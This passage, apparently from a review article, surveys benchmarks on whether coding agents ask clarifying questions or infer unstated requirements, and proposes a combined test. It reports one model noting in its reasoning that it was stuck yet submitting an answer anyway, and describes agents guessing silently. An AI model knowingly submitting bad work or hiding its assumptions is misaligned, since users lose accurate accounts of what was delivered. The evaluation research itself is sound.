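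The same calculation gives under 1% for GPT-5.4 on database tasks, far below the measured 17.3%. The model probably asked most of its useful questions in a few tasks and almost nothing in most of the others.

A higher Ask-F1 doesn't guarantee more working software. On the software tasks, GPT-5.4 had a higher Ask-F1 than Claude Opus 4.6 but solved 1.3% of the tasks, while Claude solved 9.4%. Claude asked more questions and wasted more of them, which lowered its precision, but it also resolved more gaps.

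### Failure profiles of the model families

To find out what went wrong, Trinh and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 classify more than 3,600 failed runs.

The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called `economic_resilience` to represent "stable economic conditions" and ran the query, even though the documentation stated that the column didn't exist in the production database. Giving these models the question tool barely changed their failures, since they seldom noticed that anything was missing.

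Claude Opus 4.6 more often wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 45% of the database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or knowingly submitted bad work, though that figure comes from only 20 runs without the question tool. It also explored at length, often without running the decisive query, and used up to five times as many tokens as other models.

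On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions, averaging 6.6 per task with a precision of 35.6%. The share of its tool-use failures in which it never took the critical step was 56% without the tool and 18% with it. Most of the remaining failures with the tool were wrong actions. On software tasks, Gemini asked fewer questions and the tool didn't have this effect.

These profiles may describe one version of a model better than a family, although Trinh and colleagues call them stable properties of each family. In their later results, GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task and solved 32% of the software tasks, compared with 25% and 1% for GPT-5.4.

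### SWE-Clar and the difference between understanding and delivery

HiL-Bench records whether an agent asked about a gap. An agent that asks may still misunderstand a correct answer, or understand it and write the wrong code. *SWE-Clar*, from October 2026, separately measures whether the agent understands the answer and whether it delivers the right code. It uses 100 tasks derived from jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000.

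In each task, the agent first questions a simulated client and inspects the files it was given. When it decides it knows enough, the conversation ends and the test continues with two separate copies of the agent. One builds the software and passes the task only if the software passes every acceptance test. The other answers questions about what the client wants, 512 in total across the 100 tasks. Because the copies are separate, the builder can't get hints from these questions.

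GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, passing 67% of the tasks and scoring 87.5% on the exam questions. Claude Opus 5 passed 63% of the tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 60%. With 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra also helped write the tasks, exam questions and acceptance tests, which may have given it an advantage.

For two cheaper models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

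| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GPT-5.6 Luna: questions | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 41.4% | 5% | 35.1% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 71.8% | 39% | 73.2% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 93.1% | 71% | 96.2% |

Talking to the client closed 62% of the gap between the first and last conditions for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. Agents tended to stop asking too soon. On average, the nine models in the main test had obtained full information on only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the initial request.

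Correct understanding and correct code usually went together, but in 6–8% of cases an agent explained a requirement correctly and then wrote code that failed the matching test. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that malformed historical data should cause an error, while valid but empty data should give an empty result. But its program first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so the error never occurred. A test that checked only an agent's questions would miss this failure.

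In another comparison, the two cheaper models could keep asking questions while they coded, and both did worse. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 26% of the tasks instead of 49%, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 13% instead of 39%. Their scores on the exam questions also fell. The researchers suggest that agents confuse old assumptions with new answers when both come up between edits. This would fit the evidence from multi-turn conversations that early assumptions persist, but the experiment didn't test the cause.

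*SWE-Clar* doesn't measure whether agents ask unprompted, because the prompt tells them to ask about missing agreements. HiL-Bench and the detection test in *Ambig-SWE* come closer to measuring this.

### Asking early and carrying the answers into code

*ClarifyCodeBench*, which removes details from short programming problems, adds a measure of when an agent asks. Fang and colleagues call it the Turn-discounted Key Question Rate, or TKQR. Suppose a problem has $K$ gaps and the model asks $n$ questions. Let $h_i$ be 1 if question $i$ finds a new gap and 0 otherwise. Then

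$$\text{TKQR}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)}1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

With two gaps, a model that asks two good questions in a row scores 1. If it asks a needless question before those two, it scores 0.69.

A model that asks one good question and then writes the code also scores 1, even though it missed the other gap. Fang and colleagues therefore added a second measure, Optimal Round Adherence, which falls when a model uses too few or too many rounds. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best on both measures but scored only 0.30 on TKQR and 0.50 on Optimal Round Adherence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.12 on TKQR whether or not it reasoned at length before replying.

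Performance also fell quickly as the number of gaps increased. On problems with two gaps, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time, and on problems with three gaps, almost no model found all of them. Models asked about units or rounding more often than about how to break ties or in what order to apply updates. All the models tested came out in 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may find more.

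Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) moved from short problems to whole projects in *ICAE-Bench*. They wrote detailed specifications, averaging about 6,800 tokens each, for 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The agent received a vague product request of about 280 tokens and could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases (38.2%). GPT-5.5 passed slightly fewer (37.2%) despite obtaining more of the hidden requirements (73.7%, compared with Claude's 69.6%), so finding out what the user wanted was evidently only part of the difficulty.

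An experiment with GLM-5.1 on 50 of the smaller projects supports this. Peng and colleagues added example tests to each project as files that the agent could run. The files added no information, since the agent could already get the same examples by asking. The share of test cases the agent passed still rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, while the share of hidden requirements it obtained fell slightly. A requirement is more useful to an agent when the agent can check its code against it.

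### Requirements that the project can reveal

An agent that asks about everything it doesn't know is also failing if the answers are in the project. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can find unstated requirements there. They kept the original wording of 163 real bug reports and feature requests, then used the developers' discussion, final code and tests to work out what each had left unstated, which averaged 4.5 requirements per task.

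One bug report was about a program that removed spaces when importing TSV files, which separate columns with tabs. The report didn't mention that imports of CSV files, which use commas, had to stay the same. An agent that changed the import code shared by both formats would fix the reported bug but break CSV imports.

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each. The agents solved an average of 31.5% of the tasks. The researchers then looked for where each run first went wrong by comparing it with the reference requirements and plan. Missing an unstated requirement was the main problem in 24.5–46.0% of runs. Developers can learn more from this comparison than from a pass rate, although some of the references may record one developer's choice when another would have been equally good.

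Even the user may not know what the project requires. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks the agent to add a module that retries the payment. According to the shop's records, the first payment usually went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. Asking the owner wouldn't help, because the owner hasn't noticed this.

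The TiGanEval benchmark has 64 tasks with five requirements each, and the opening request never covers more than two. The agent can discover every requirement from the code, the records or by running an experiment. Eight frontier models scored 53–67 percentage points lower than they did with a complete specification. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, fell from 64.1% to 10.9%. After each failed submission, the simulated user described a visible consequence, such as a double charge. GPT-5.6-Sol still solved only 29.7% of the tasks within four submissions, often because agents fixed the reported case without satisfying the rule behind it.

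Liu and colleagues tried a plan mode on three models, and it didn't help. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan.

The researchers also read 100 failed runs and found breakdowns that the scores didn't reveal. Of the 18 runs by Qwen and Gemma models, 14 ended in either a loop of identical tool calls or rereading that filled the model's context. These models' near-zero scores are therefore weak evidence of how well they infer requirements. In another 21 of the 100 runs, the agent ran a check that printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it.

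Liu and colleagues examined 100 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents to see how common such gaps are. In 56 of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from what the agent had already seen. A good evaluation needs both gaps that the agent should resolve by investigating and gaps that it should ask the user about.

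### Errors from simulated users

Most of these benchmarks use a language model to simulate the user, because tests with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat, but this substitution affects the results. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, in which an agent handled a customer's request. The simulated users were more cooperative than the people and varied less. They gave more information at the start, objected less when something went wrong and often rated the agent more favourably.

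*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

Both studies used customer-service tasks. The effect may be at least as large in programming, judging by a test in *ICAE-Bench*. Peng and colleagues kept the coding agent and the prepared answers the same and changed only the simulated user, the model that selected the answers. The share of passed test cases ranged from 27.4% to 40.7%. It was lowest with the simulated user that revealed the most requirements, though it's unclear from the experiment why.

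A simulated user can also depart from its own instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks for this and finds that the most common failure hardly shows in the agent's score. Researchers therefore need to check the conversations too, because a plausible score doesn't prove that the simulated user behaved as intended.

*SWE-Clar* has a second model review every reply before the agent sees it. The reviewer flagged 561 of 4,418 replies for revision. In 46% of those cases, the revision replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and in about 3% it did the reverse. Without the review, roughly 260 wrong answers would have reached the agents, and agents could have failed for following them.

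HiL-Bench avoids invented answers by returning only prepared text, but its tool can reject a good question. In a check against human labels, the tool recognised 91% of valid questions. If a task has four gaps and the agent asks one good question about each, the chance that the tool accepts all four is $0.91^4$, or about 69%. The agent can rephrase and has three attempts at the task, which reduces the effect of these rejections. But the runs with complete information don't use the tool, so a little of the measured fall may come from the tool rather than the agent's judgement.

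### Errors from model judges

Language models also grade much of what the agents do, and they seem reliable when the grading task is narrow. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether a question matched a known gap, then compared a sample of its decisions with human ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.89, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Broader judgements are much less dependable. Peng and colleagues had a model and three graduate students rate the same 200 projects for design quality and similarity to the original. The model's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.37–0.47. The students also agreed poorly with one another, so better models alone might not solve this.

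The judge behind the HiL-Bench failure profiles gave nearly the same labels when it classified the runs again (kappa of 0.93), but a judge can repeat the same mistake consistently. The researchers spot-checked its labels against their own but don't report how closely the two sets agreed.

### A combined test

Each of these benchmarks covers part of the problem. None of them checks whether an agent disclosed its assumptions or whether all its files follow the same reading. A single test could cover these too, using several versions of each task. For the request to remove duplicate orders, they might be:

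| Version | What the agent receives | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | "Keep the row with the most recent date" | Write the code |
| Answer in the project | "Keep the latest", with a file that defines "latest" | Read the file, then write the code |
| Answer known only to the user | "Keep the latest", with no further evidence | Ask, or choose and state the choice |

In the last version, the test would randomly set the user's intended meaning to either the date or the position in the file. An agent that always guesses dates would be right only half the time, even if dates seem the more natural reading. When a task has a single fixed answer, an agent can score well by making the same assumptions as the test writer.

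The score should charge for each question and distinguish a silent wrong guess from a disclosed one. As an illustration, suppose correct code earns 1 point, a silent wrong guess loses 1, a disclosed wrong guess earns 0, and each question costs 0.1. Suppose also that the agents write correct code whenever they know what the user wants. On an equal mix of clear tasks and tasks that only the user can settle, they would score:

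| Behaviour | Pass rate, clear tasks | Pass rate, all tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses silently | 100% | 75% | 0.50 |
| Guesses and states the choice | 100% | 75% | 0.75 |
| Asks one question on unclear tasks only | 100% | 100% | 0.95 |
| Asks one question on every task | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |
| Asks ten questions on every task | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |

The pass rate on clear tasks doesn't distinguish between these agents. Adding unclear tasks reveals guessing, but not the difference between silent and stated guesses or the burden of needless questions. The scoring weights are arbitrary, so evaluators should also publish the separate counts so readers can apply their own. For an irreversible deletion, a disclosed wrong guess should lose as many points as a silent one, and evaluators should compare the system's state before and after the run, as UnderSpecBench does.

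The agent's final message would count as disclosure only if it named both the choice and the alternative. Model judges handle this kind of narrow matching question well, though people should still check a sample. A small penalty for each irrelevant assumption in the message would discourage agents from listing everything they did.

A test can detect blended readings without a judge by running each program's functions on files where the two meanings of "latest" give different results, as in the earlier order program. It can then compare how often programs mix the meanings when the request is clear and when it is unclear. If 12 of 100 programs did so for the unclear request and 4 of 100 for the clear one, the difference of 8 percentage points could still be due to chance. Several hundred programs for each version of the request would give a firmer answer.

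Testing for repetition requires long runs with the same harness, temperature and effort setting that customers get, because these settings can greatly affect the results. In *ICAE-Bench*, moving GPT-5.5 from Claude Code to OpenHands cut its share of passed test cases on the smaller projects from 53.3% to 31.5%. The test should count outputs that repeat until they reach the length limit, and actions that an agent repeats with the same result when nothing has changed in between. It should include successful runs, since an agent may waste an hour in a loop and still finish the task.

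Detecting rare loops takes many sessions. If 1% of sessions end in a loop, a test of 100 sessions has a 37% chance of containing none, and getting that chance below 5% takes about 300 sessions. Some sessions should also pause for more than an hour and then resume, to catch bugs like the one in Claude Code in March 2026.
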